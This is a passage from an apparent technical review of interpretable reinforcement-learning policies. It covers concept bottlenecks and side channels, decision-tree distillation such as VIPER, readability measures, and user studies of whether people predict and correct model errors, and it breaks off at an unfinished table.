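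Corrections worked much less well with the side channel. On real robots, where corrections had rescued the strict policy, the policy with the side channel won two of 20 games without corrections and none with them. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that the important errors were in the distances and angles, which nobody could correct in the unnamed units. In support of this, the strict policy won only 20% of its games when they corrected just its strategy, target and range.

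A side channel can also be a whole second policy. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combine a policy made of readable rules with a neural network that sees the pixels. One rule for the game Kangaroo, for example, tells the agent to go up when it is on a ladder. A language model wrote the rules, and training adjusted their weights. A third component decides how much influence each policy has:

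π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

If β is 0.9 and "punch" has a probability of 0.8 under the network and 0.1 under the rules, the agent punches with probability 0.73.

The table compares this mixture with the better of two neural agents in each game and with NUDGE, an agent that uses only logical rules. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 100 is a human reference score.

| Game | BlendRL | Better neural agent | NUDGE |
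|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 474 | 98 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 95 | 61 | −4 |
| Donkey Kong | 48 | 28 | 2 |

β is the useful part for an auditor, because readable rules can set it too. In Kangaroo, these rules favour the neural network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and the logical policy when nothing is around. The auditor can then see when the unreadable network is in control, but these are also the most dangerous moments. A driving policy built the same way might use readable rules on an empty road and an unreadable network when a child runs into the street.

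### Reward and readable rules

Even with complete concepts, a readable policy may perform badly because its rule is too simple. Debot and Marra give an example with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer should be yes if exactly one of them is true. A linear head can't compute this from the concepts alone. If it has a side channel, the encoder can use it to supply the missing combinations, and the head's weights will still be easy to read even though the answer depends on unnamed units. In the digit-addition task, models with linear heads were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. When Debot and Marra gave one model rules from decision trees, it did almost perfectly on both measures.

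In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) examined the same question across many control tasks. They trained about 40,000 simpler policies to imitate large neural networks that already performed well. The simpler policies were linear formulas, two kinds of decision tree, and small neural networks. The tasks included balancing a pole, moving a simulated robot, and playing Atari games from lists of objects.

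To compare readability without recruiting people, they rewrote each policy as a plain sequence of Python operations. They used the time it took to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of working it out by hand, and the size of the program as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

No type of policy was best for every task. A small neural network offered the best balance of reward and readability in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and a decision tree did in Pong. In LunarLander, making the policy more readable did not reduce reward, up to a point. In Pong, only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting accidental details of its training data.

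Some fairly readable policies solved Pong (20 input numbers) and the simulated running robot HalfCheetah (17), but none of the simpler policies solved Seaquest (180). When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict how readable the good policies for a task would be, the number of inputs was the most important factor on both measures.

A readable policy for Seaquest may still be possible despite the failure reported here. The trees were limited to 128 nodes and the networks to two layers of 16 units, and all of them learned by imitation. A different training method or better inputs might work. It is also unclear how far the measures reflect human understanding, since a longer program with familiar steps can be easier to follow than a short one.

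### From small games to open-ended tasks

Several concept policies have performed as well as ordinary ones, but mostly in environments where incompleteness is easy to avoid. Four numbers fully describe the state of the pole-balancing game. In Pong, the positions and speeds of two paddles and a ball cover almost everything relevant. If the concepts include all of this, I(Y; X | C) is close to zero by design, and equal performance mainly shows that training worked.

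A weak opponent can also hide a loss in performance. The bottleneck did not measurably hurt Pravetz's Go agents, but their opponent was weak enough to lose to a policy that couldn't respond to the board.

The list of concepts is much harder to complete when the task is open-ended. A household robot would need concepts for every object it might handle and every way a job could go wrong, including cases its designers never thought of. Definitions also may not carry over between settings. *GRAIL* (2026) notes that designers of rule-based agents usually write a function by hand for each concept, and that even "left" can mean different things in different games. Its agent learns these definitions for each environment with help from a language model, but somebody still has to supply the list of concepts.

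Language models provide some evidence that bottlenecks reduce performance outside small games. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the unnamed residual from one model lowered its score on a common-sense test from about 0.36 to 0.31.

A more informative test for policies would start with a complete list of concepts, gradually shorten it, and measure reward and side-channel use at each step. Espinosa Zarlenga asks researchers to report how their models perform as concept lists become less complete. Raman and colleagues varied the number of concepts in small environments, and Zabounidis and colleagues removed some concepts from the tag game, but neither team measured how often a side channel changed the policy's actions.

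## Reading the rule that turns concepts into actions

An auditor who has a complete list of accurate concepts still doesn't know what the policy does with them. If the head is a large neural network, the auditor can see that "the light is red" went in and "brake" came out, but can learn the rule connecting them only by trying many combinations of values. Designers can avoid this by making the head simple enough to read. The usual choices are a linear formula, a decision tree, a short program or a very small neural network.

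### Four kinds of readable head

A linear head multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a score for each action, and takes the action with the highest score. Kohler and colleagues give an example for MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the scores are

push left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

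coast = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63

push right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.03 gets scores of −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the policy pushes right. If the car is rolling left at the same speed, pushing left scores highest, at 1.02. The rule here amounts to "push the way the car is already moving", but finding that out takes some arithmetic, even with only two inputs. A linear head for the bird classifier described earlier, with 112 attributes and 200 species, has 22,400 weights.

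A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, usually on one input each, in which the result of one test determines which test comes next. A small one for the driving policy might be:

1. If "a pedestrian is in the lane" is above 0.5, brake hard.
2. Otherwise, if "the light is red" is above 0.5, brake gently.
3. Otherwise, if "the gap ahead is under ten metres" is above 0.5, stop accelerating.
4. Otherwise, accelerate.

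Suppose the three values are 0.02, 0.97 and 0.10. Line 1 doesn't apply and line 2 does, so the car brakes gently and the head never uses the gap value. If the image shows that the light was green, the auditor can change the 0.97 to 0 and continue to line 4, where the car accelerates. The tree also shows that, for every possible observation, the car never accelerates while any of the three values is above 0.5.

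A tree can make some leakage visible. The leaky head described earlier braked hard when the pedestrian value was above 0.85 and gently when it was between 0.5 and 0.85. Written as a tree, that head tests the same yes-or-no concept against two thresholds, which would give an auditor a reason to ask what the second one is for.

Short programs can also contain loops. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, print a ten-line policy for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. Its instructions apply to every unit the player controls, so the program stays the same length however many there are. But a reader can't interpret the lines separately, because a later instruction can't overwrite an action that an earlier one has already given a unit.

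A small neural network is the hardest of the four to work through by hand. With two layers of 16 units, it needs 672 multiplications to choose one of Pong's six actions from 20 inputs, while a balanced tree with 64 leaves needs six comparisons. Reading the tree's whole policy, however, means reading 63 tests. Kohler and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand as a whole than a very deep tree.

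### Distilling a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning normally improves a policy through many small adjustments to its weights, which doesn't work with the yes-or-no tests in a decision tree. The usual solution is distillation, in which a network learns the task and a tree then learns to imitate the network. The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018).

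1. The trained network plays, and the algorithm records each state and the network's action in it.
2. Each state gets a weight, w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the agent first takes action a. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action.
3. The algorithm draws a training set from the recorded states, favouring those with high weights, and fits a tree to it.
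4. The tree plays. Its mistakes take it to states that the network never visited, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each. These examples join the collection, and the process returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds (80 for Pong), the algorithm keeps the best tree.

The weights concentrate the tree's limited number of tests on the states where the choice of action matters most. Suppose the driving policy's best action on an empty road is worth 50 points and its worst is worth 48, while with a pedestrian ahead they are worth 50 and −950. The weights are the differences, 2 and 1,000, so the algorithm is 500 times as likely to draw the pedestrian frame as the empty-road frame.

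Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why counting disagreements with the network is not enough. An agent walks along a row of positions. The largest reward is off to one side near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The policy "always go left" matches the best policy everywhere except at the turn toward the largest reward, so it misses that reward and earns nothing. "Always go right" earns nearly the full reward, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere. An auditor told that a tree agrees with its network 99% of the time should therefore check what happens in the 1% of cases where they disagree.

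In the version of Pong used to test VIPER, its tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967. The benefit of the weights may depend on the setting. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) found that on the original Atari Pong, trees of the same size did about equally well with and without the weights. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

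### Trees grow with the task

Bastani and colleagues' own results show how quickly a tree can outgrow its readers.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Atari Pong tree has 385 leaves, each a separate rule, and the robot's tree has 4,879. An auditor can still trace any single action, but nobody could hold the whole policy in mind.

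Better inputs can shorten a decision tree. An ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a fixed threshold, so it can't directly test whether the ball is above the paddle and has to divide the screen into bands instead. With eight bands, it needs seven tests to locate the paddle and eight more for the ball, and it will still make mistakes when the two are nearly level. If the inputs include the concept "ball is above paddle", the tree needs only one test.

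The trees in Kohler et al. (2024) get a similar benefit by testing the difference between two inputs. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games, while trees that tested one input at a time fell far short. The two-input trees still did worse than the networks in Tennis and on a simulated walking robot.

Engineers can also prune a large tree afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the branches that a policy uses least and keep each change only if the reward stays high enough. In a spacecraft-landing task where a score of 200 counts as solved, the average score was 237 with 1,024 leaves and 206 with 32, though scores varied widely between landings. Ringer and Tokic check the reward because they recognise that some rarely used branches are essential, but a check of average reward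 can miss the loss of a branch that the policy needs once in 10,000 episodes. The least-used branches may be the ones for emergencies, so an auditor should read the record that Ringer and Tokic keep of every accepted cut.

A short tree doesn't help much if its inputs have no meaning. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils Atari policies into trees whose inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the image. A person can check whether the seventh number is above its threshold but not whether it should be, because the number has no label to compare with what is on the screen.

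### Which version is running

Distillation leaves engineers with two policies, and findings about one may not hold for the other. Bastani and colleagues encountered this problem in a simplified version of Pong, where a paddle returns a ball that bounces off the walls. Their 31-node tree played perfectly in testing. They then used Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, to search for starting positions from which the tree could lose, and found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when it started near the edge of the screen.

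The original network did not have this fault, though Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others. They repaired the tree by adding one test at the top, then used a second search to prove that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers every permitted starting position in their model of the game, so it is much stronger evidence than any number of test games. But it applies only to the tree. If the network is the policy that runs and the tree only describes it, the auditor has found a fault that the network doesn't have and proved a guarantee that the network may not meet.

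A computer can check a tree that is too large for a person to read. For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could shift before the action changed, which took under three seconds per state. The same calculation for a neural network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states, and the fifth was unfinished after an hour.

Either the tree or the network can score higher. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, the tree for a running robot scored 5,023 and its network scored 8,898, but in one landing task the tree scored 233 and the network scored 149.

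*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that distilled trees perform poorly when no tree fits the network well, so some researchers train the tree itself. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, do this by replacing each yes-or-no test with a gradual one:

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ)))

x is the list of inputs, β their weights, φ a threshold, and α controls how sharply the test changes from "no" to "yes". Every test uses all the inputs, and the action is a blend of all the leaves, so this soft tree is trainable but hard to read. To make it readable, Silva and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight at each test and round the result to yes or no. The table shows the average rewards of their best policies.

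| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Readable tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

In the landing task, converting the soft tree into a readable one changed the policy so much that an auditor can learn little about the soft tree from the readable one. If an auditor asks what is running, "We use a decision tree" is therefore not enough.

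### Can people predict these policies?

Silva and colleagues tested their readable policies for pole balancing in an online questionnaire with 15 people. Each participant worked out what the agent would do in five states under each of three policies: a tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action, like the four-line example) and a simplified neural network. Participants finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and easier to interpret.

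The researchers had made the network easier to follow for this comparison by reducing its weights to on-or-off values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up. But the analysis covers ratings and completion times, not how many predictions were right. Pole balancing is also about the easiest task for a tree, so the result doesn't show that people could use a tree with hundreds of nodes.

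*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022) measured how often 231 people correctly predicted the actions of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each participant first watched short clips and predicted the car's next actions in four situations without help. They then repeated the tasks with an explanation of the car's policy, given as a tree, an if-else program, a plain description in words, or a simplified and indented version of that description.

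People with the tree did best, getting an estimated 1.1 more of the four questions right than people with the plain text and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, so a designer who relied on users' ratings would have chosen a less helpful format.

The advantage also depended on the reader. Among people with little computer science experience, those given the simplified text predicted better than those given the tree or the program. One participant said the program made them "second guess" their first answer. An audit team of engineers and a panel of ordinary road users may therefore need different presentations of the same policy.

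Ratings of a policy can also be misleading, because they can depend on which of its runs people have seen. Before the test, some participants saw a video in which the car reached the finish line, and others saw one in which it crashed. The same policy produced both videos, but people who had seen the car succeed had a better attitude towards it. The video had no detectable effect on participants' predictions.

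The study did not include a neural network, so it compares ways of presenting a readable policy but can't show how much readability itself helps. The policies were also small, because the people who originally wrote them used trees at most four levels deep. Neither study tested whether people could catch the policy's mistakes, which in the apartment-price experiments was a different skill from predicting the output.

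In a 2024 study, Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine-learning practitioners, who compared four kinds of readable Pong policy. The tree programs got the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. Given what Tambwekar and colleagues found about preferences, these ratings are weak evidence that the practitioners could better predict what those programs would do.

### How many concepts a person can use

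A readable rule can still overwhelm people if it uses too many concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with 125 people and a classifier that names the type of scene in a photograph. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, saw the resulting scores for four possible answers, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. A fourth group saw example photographs instead.

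| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the classifier's answer | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the researchers worked out predictions from the concepts that participants had marked. These predictions were barely better than those people made from examples, and they varied widely between participants.

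When the researchers asked how many concepts an explanation should use, given that longer ones were more often correct, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. This led to the advice to show people at most 32 concepts, which later work has adopted. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), for example, treats 32 as a strict upper limit. But the limit rests mainly on participants' stated preferences. Their ability to recognise concepts already fell between 8 and 16 concepts, while their predictions barely changed, so there is no sharp boundary at 32.

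For policies, time may be the tighter limit. A car that makes 20 decisions a second makes almost 350 in the 17 seconds people needed for eight concepts. Nobody can check decisions that fast, so the auditor has to choose which frames to examine afterwards. A tree makes each frame easier to examine because each decision uses only the concepts on one path. A balanced tree that tests 112 different concepts needs at most seven of them for any action, whereas a linear head may use all 112 every time.

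### Measuring readability without people

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Kohler and colleagues, for example, used computing time and program size to compare policies in 2025. These measures partly reflect the software unless every policy is written in the same plain form. In their 2024 work, trees with 64 tests took 79 microseconds per action as Python programs but 236 microseconds in a standard machine-learning library, although the rules were the same.

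The two measures can disagree. By time, trees were more readable than neural networks, but by size, networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues checked these rankings against the conclusions of earlier user studies and recruited no participants themselves. That check supports a broad ordering of policy types, but it doesn't establish that a policy with half the computing time is any easier for a person to predict. Renaming "a pedestrian is in the lane" to "input 7" would also make a policy much harder to audit without changing its computing time.

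Bashir and colleagues use language models as readers instead. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in everyday language, another checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, and a third tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score is

LINT = average of B(π, π′)

where π is the original program, π′ the best of five reconstructions, and B a measure of how similarly they behave.

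Ten ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting scored 1, while ten programs for the same tasks from a contest for unreadable code scored 0. For 20 MicroRTS policies, the reconstruction chose the same action as the original in 94% of states. Agreement fell to 87% when Bashir and colleagues added ten useless lines to each program, and to 73% when they added 23. Another policy picked at random from the set agreed with the original about as often as that.

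The score drops as programs become more cluttered, but Bashir and colleagues assumed, without testing it on people, that clutter makes programs less readable. They still regard user studies as the gold standard. They also warn that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than a beginner does, and they advise against training programs to maximise the score, since the explanations could then become a code between the models that people can't read.

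*ConSim* (2025) applies a similar idea to concept-based explanations of classifiers, using language models instead of people to predict the classifier's answers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that these models can make predictions without using the explanation they are supposed to test. For example, a model that knows how people drive will predict that a car brakes at a red light whether or not it has seen the car's decision tree.

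People can do this too, which is why Tambwekar and colleagues had everyone make predictions before seeing an explanation. An automated test needs the same baseline. It should also include situations in which the policy does something a sensible driver would not, because those are the only ones where a correct prediction has to come from the tree.

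## Whether people catch and correct more mistakes

Someone who can predict what a policy will do may still not notice when it makes a mistake. A concept layer lets people check its values against the scene and correct them by hand, but this prevents a bad decision only if the person notices the wrong value and the policy head outputs a suitable action from the corrected one.

### How an intervention is carried out

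An intervention replaces one concept value, leaves the others unchanged and reruns the head. The hard part is choosing the new value.

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues could replace the predicted clinical grade with the true one. Their jointly and sequentially trained bird classifiers were harder to correct because the heads received each concept's raw value, before the model converted it to a probability between 0 and 1. A probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinitely large raw value, so there is no obvious number to enter for "true". Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of each unit's raw values across the training data for "true" and the 5th percentile for "false".

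Suppose a driving policy's pedestrian unit produces 1,000 raw values in training. Sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th is −4.1 and the 950th is 3.2. The auditor enters 3.2 (a probability of about 96%) to report a pedestrian and −4.1 (about 2%) to report an empty lane. The head often received values like these in training, so it should handle them normally.

This rule can fail for rare concepts. If pedestrians appear in only 20 of 1,000 frames, even a perfect encoder gives its top 20 values to those frames, so the 950th value, counting up from the lowest, comes from a frame with no pedestrian. An auditor who followed the rule would report a pedestrian using a value that means "no pedestrian". This problem matters for policies because concepts about emergencies are usually rare. Taking the percentile only from frames where the concept is true avoids it.

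Koh and colleagues also trained a head that received probabilities, so a person could enter 0 or 1 directly. Corrections then worked better, but the error rate without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. If the concept value also carries leaked information, the correction erases that information, and choosing a different number doesn't help.

With a policy, the auditor also has to decide how long a correction lasts. At 20 frames per second, the encoder overwrites a corrected value after a twentieth of a second. In the robot tag game, a program corrected the values at every step to avoid this.

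### Corrections without people

In Koh and colleagues' tests, a program filled in the true concept values from the dataset, without any radiologist or birdwatcher taking part. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grading scale from 0 to 3. The bird classifiers also improved substantially, but only after the program corrected several groups of attributes, such as wing colour.

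Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike. They also say it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist working with the model outperforms either one alone.

Several papers from 2026 still test "human intervention" without humans. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written description of the image as its bottleneck. The test added a concept typical of the correct class to each description, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the most often confused classes. A person could do this only if they already knew the correct class. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates a person who finds a concept that is absent from the image but contributed strongly to a wrong answer, then reduces its influence.

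Intervening on a model's concepts can introduce new errors even when the concept labels are correct. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on bird photographs that strengthened every concept labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. The change corrected 61% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong, which is about one new error for every two corrected.

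These tests are useful for checking that the head responds well to true values, but they don't test whether people notice that something is wrong and know the right value.

### Seeing the formula and missing the error

The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are the largest test of noticing discussed here. The formula of their two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

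For an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives a price of $1,516,000. Anyone reading it can see that a third bathroom adds $350,000 even if there is only one bedroom. Yet people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

The table shows the size of this effect in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics and group sizes. A positive number means that people who saw the workings corrected the price less.

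| Experiment | Effect of visible workings |
|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3. People wrote down their own estimates before meeting the model | 0.01 |
| 4. Without a warning about the odd layout | 0.37 |
| 4. With a warning | 0.00 |

These effects are small to moderate. In the first experiment, the difference was about $37,000 on an apartment priced at $1.5 million. In a milder case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the model's workings departed from its price by about as much as people who didn't, but their estimates of the real price were worse.

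The effect on predicting the model was much larger. People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's prices better than the other groups did, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. But in how closely they followed the model on ordinary apartments, they differed from people with the hidden eight-feature model by only about 0.06 in both experiments. People would have done better on average by copying the model's prices than by adjusting them.

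Information overload is one explanation for the missed errors. Another is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's output before giving their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who understood the formula guessed, correctly, that the model would give a very high price, and they may then have kept their own estimates close to it. Those who saw no formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and started their own estimates from a better number. Understanding the model may therefore have made its error harder to correct.

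Anchoring on this guess can't fully explain the effect, which remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step. The warning removed the effect, which fits overload better than anchoring. The third experiment suggests that having people commit to their own judgement before they see the model could also help.

Having a model also made people worse at pricing the two-bathroom apartment than having none. It had sold for $649,000, but the models predicted at least $1.1 million. People overtrusted the models, meaning they relied on them more than was warranted, whether the models' workings were visible or hidden.

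But the researchers themselves found the formula useful. They designed the odd apartments by reading it and seeing that it would overvalue bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. They were working much more like auditors than the participants were, because they had time to study the rule and look for inputs that would break it, while participants had to price one apartment after another. The experiments are therefore better evidence about people who supervise a model case by case than about people who audit it in advance.

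### Checking concepts instead of weights

In the apartment experiments, all the inputs were correct and the fault was in the rule. A concept bottleneck can also fail because its encoder gets a concept wrong, and people can check for that by looking at the input.

Bogani and colleagues tested this with 363 people who judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". Each person judged ten emails, and the model was wrong about two of them. One group worked alone, a second saw the model's verdict, a third also saw which concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could edit those concepts as well.

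People were right 76% of the time when working alone, 81% when they saw the model's verdict, and 83% when they saw the concepts, whether or not they could edit them. The differences among the three groups with help were not statistically significant. But on the emails the model got wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the verdict (p = 0.047).

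This is some of the best evidence that a concept display helps people catch mistakes. The overall figures imply that both groups answered correctly about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the display didn't make people reject good advice much more often. But the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and each person saw only two wrong verdicts.

Bogani and colleagues ran a second study with 342 people, who had to distinguish two sparrow species. They expected this task to be less familiar but its concepts, such as "striped chest", to be more objective. From both studies, they conclude that concept bottlenecks can work better than verdicts alone, especially when people can edit the concepts. This happened only when the task seemed hard, the concepts were easy to identify and people used the controls.

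The experiment randomly assigned people to the last condition, the editing group, but they chose for themselves whether to edit. Those who did may also have looked at the pictures more carefully, which would raise their scores even if editing did nothing. The second study also excluded 209 of its 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks or switching browser tabs too often, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than typical users.

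### Doctors and Blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2026) studied how people use a concept bottleneck's controls in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. In their first study, 12 participants with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck with 22 clinical concepts gave a second opinion, which was right on seven of the ten images. Everyone had a slider for each concept, and half also saw saliency maps.

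Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Those who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not (p = 0.46). Since everyone saw the concepts, the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

The second study tested a model that is closer to a policy. Its input was a picture of the cards in a game of Blackjack, and its output was a recommendation to take another card, stop or surrender. Its concepts were facts such as the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. The 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, each played 14 games with the model's recommendations. The eight groups of participants differed in how accurate their model was and how much of it they could see.

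Furby and colleagues made a less accurate model by training it on a deck whose aces and sevens had a different design. On ordinary cards, it recommended the right move 81% of the time, compared with 99% for the accurate model.

People who saw the concepts agreed with the model more often than people who saw only its advice (p = 0.036) and chose the right move more often (p = 0.042). Of the 52 people who had sliders, 23 used them. Their agreement with the model rose significantly, but they were not significantly more accurate than people without sliders (p = 0.27) or people who had sliders and did not use them (p = 0.195).

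The p-values make these results look stronger than they are. All the tests were one-tailed, meaning they could detect a difference in only one direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the first two values to 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. Furby and colleagues also report ten such p-values. A standard correction for that many comparisons would lower the limit to 0.005, which none of the ten p-values would meet.

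The averages behind the accuracy tests are also uncertain because the published table appears to contain errors. The rows for all users of the accurate model and all users of the inaccurate model repeat the figures for the groups without explanations. The labels for people who did and did not intervene also seem to be swapped, since they contradict the text and the smaller groups' averages. If the smaller groups' averages are right, seeing the concepts raised accuracy from about 85% to 91% with the accurate model and from 78% to 81% with the inaccurate one.

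### Why human corrections help less than simulated ones

Furby and colleagues repeated Koh and colleagues' test with the changes people had actually made. These changes usually made the concept values more accurate, but mostly did not make the model's answers more accurate. The answers improved or held steady only for the inaccurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues think the models rely on different concepts from the ones people consider important.

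A simpler partial explanation is that many of the changes were not corrections. Furby and colleagues counted a change as a correction if somebody moved a slider once, to a value close to 0 or 1. Only 83 of the 243 changes in the Blackjack study met this definition. In the other 160, people were mostly trying out values to see how the model would respond. This is a sensible way to learn about a model, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the model's answers.

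People also sometimes replace correct values with wrong ones. Let e be the share of concept values that the encoder gets wrong, h the share of those that a person fixes, and f the share of correct values that the person spoils. The error rate after the person's review is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

A simulated intervention on every concept has h = 1 and f = 0, so it removes all the errors. A real person's review helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces, meaning e·h is greater than (1 − e)·f.

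Suppose a player fixes 70% of the wrong concept values. With the accurate Blackjack model, which got about 0.2% of its values wrong, the player would fix more values than they broke only if they changed fewer than about one in 800 correct values. With the inaccurate model, which got 3.6% wrong, the limit would be about one in 40. Human correction is therefore most useful when the encoder is poor, which fits what Furby and colleagues found. A team with a very accurate encoder may gain little from letting people edit its output, unless the display also shows which values are doubtful.

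People in these studies were fairly good at directing their corrections to the concepts that were wrong. In the email study, participants intervened mainly when the model had misdetected a concept. In the Blackjack study, people made fewer changes to concepts that were already right as they gained experience, but kept making about two changes per hand when concepts were wrong.

Two earlier studies described by Furby and colleagues also suggest that it matters who knows the true value. In one, people edited the concepts that a recommendation system used to choose documents for them, and the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. The users presumably knew their own interests well enough to make reliable corrections. In the other, people labelling images with a model's help were right 73.6% of the time with fixed predictions and 72.7% of the time when they could tell the model where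 to look.

### Agreement as a measure of trust

Furby and colleagues use agreement with the model as a proxy for trust. In the dermatology study, participants agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 82% of the images where they left the sliders alone, and on 66% of the images where they moved them. The model was right 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that using the sliders helped people match their trust to the model's accuracy.

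The numbers don't show that the sliders helped people catch mistakes. People may just have used the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. And even if people agreed with the model as often as it was right, they may not have agreed on the images it got right. If a model is right on seven of ten images and a doctor agrees with it on seven, the doctor could be right on all ten or on only four. A doctor who agreed on seven images chosen at random would be right 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% for always copying the model.

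The Blackjack study's headline measure is also a problem because it counted agreement with any of the model's suggestions, including those it made after a player had moved the sliders. Players could therefore raise the agreement rate by adjusting the concepts until the model suggested the move they wanted. On the roughly 60 moves where people used the sliders, the model's first suggestion matched the player's choice 77% of the time and its last suggestion matched 83% of the time. The rate was 87% when a match with any suggestion counted.

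A better test of overtrust counts how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, as the email study did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies it covered used simulated advice instead of a working AI system. It warns that people may behave differently with real systems.

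Asking people how good an explanation was doesn't solve the problem either. Blackjack players who had an accurate model and no explanations rated the explanations 0.74 out of 1 on average, the same as players who had the accurate model, concepts and sliders.

### Explanations of agents that already exist

Two 2025 studies tested people on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Neither study used a bottleneck, so both show how well people do with tools that explain an ordinary policy after training.

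In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each agent had a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw a game screen with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and picked its goal from the four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

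| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
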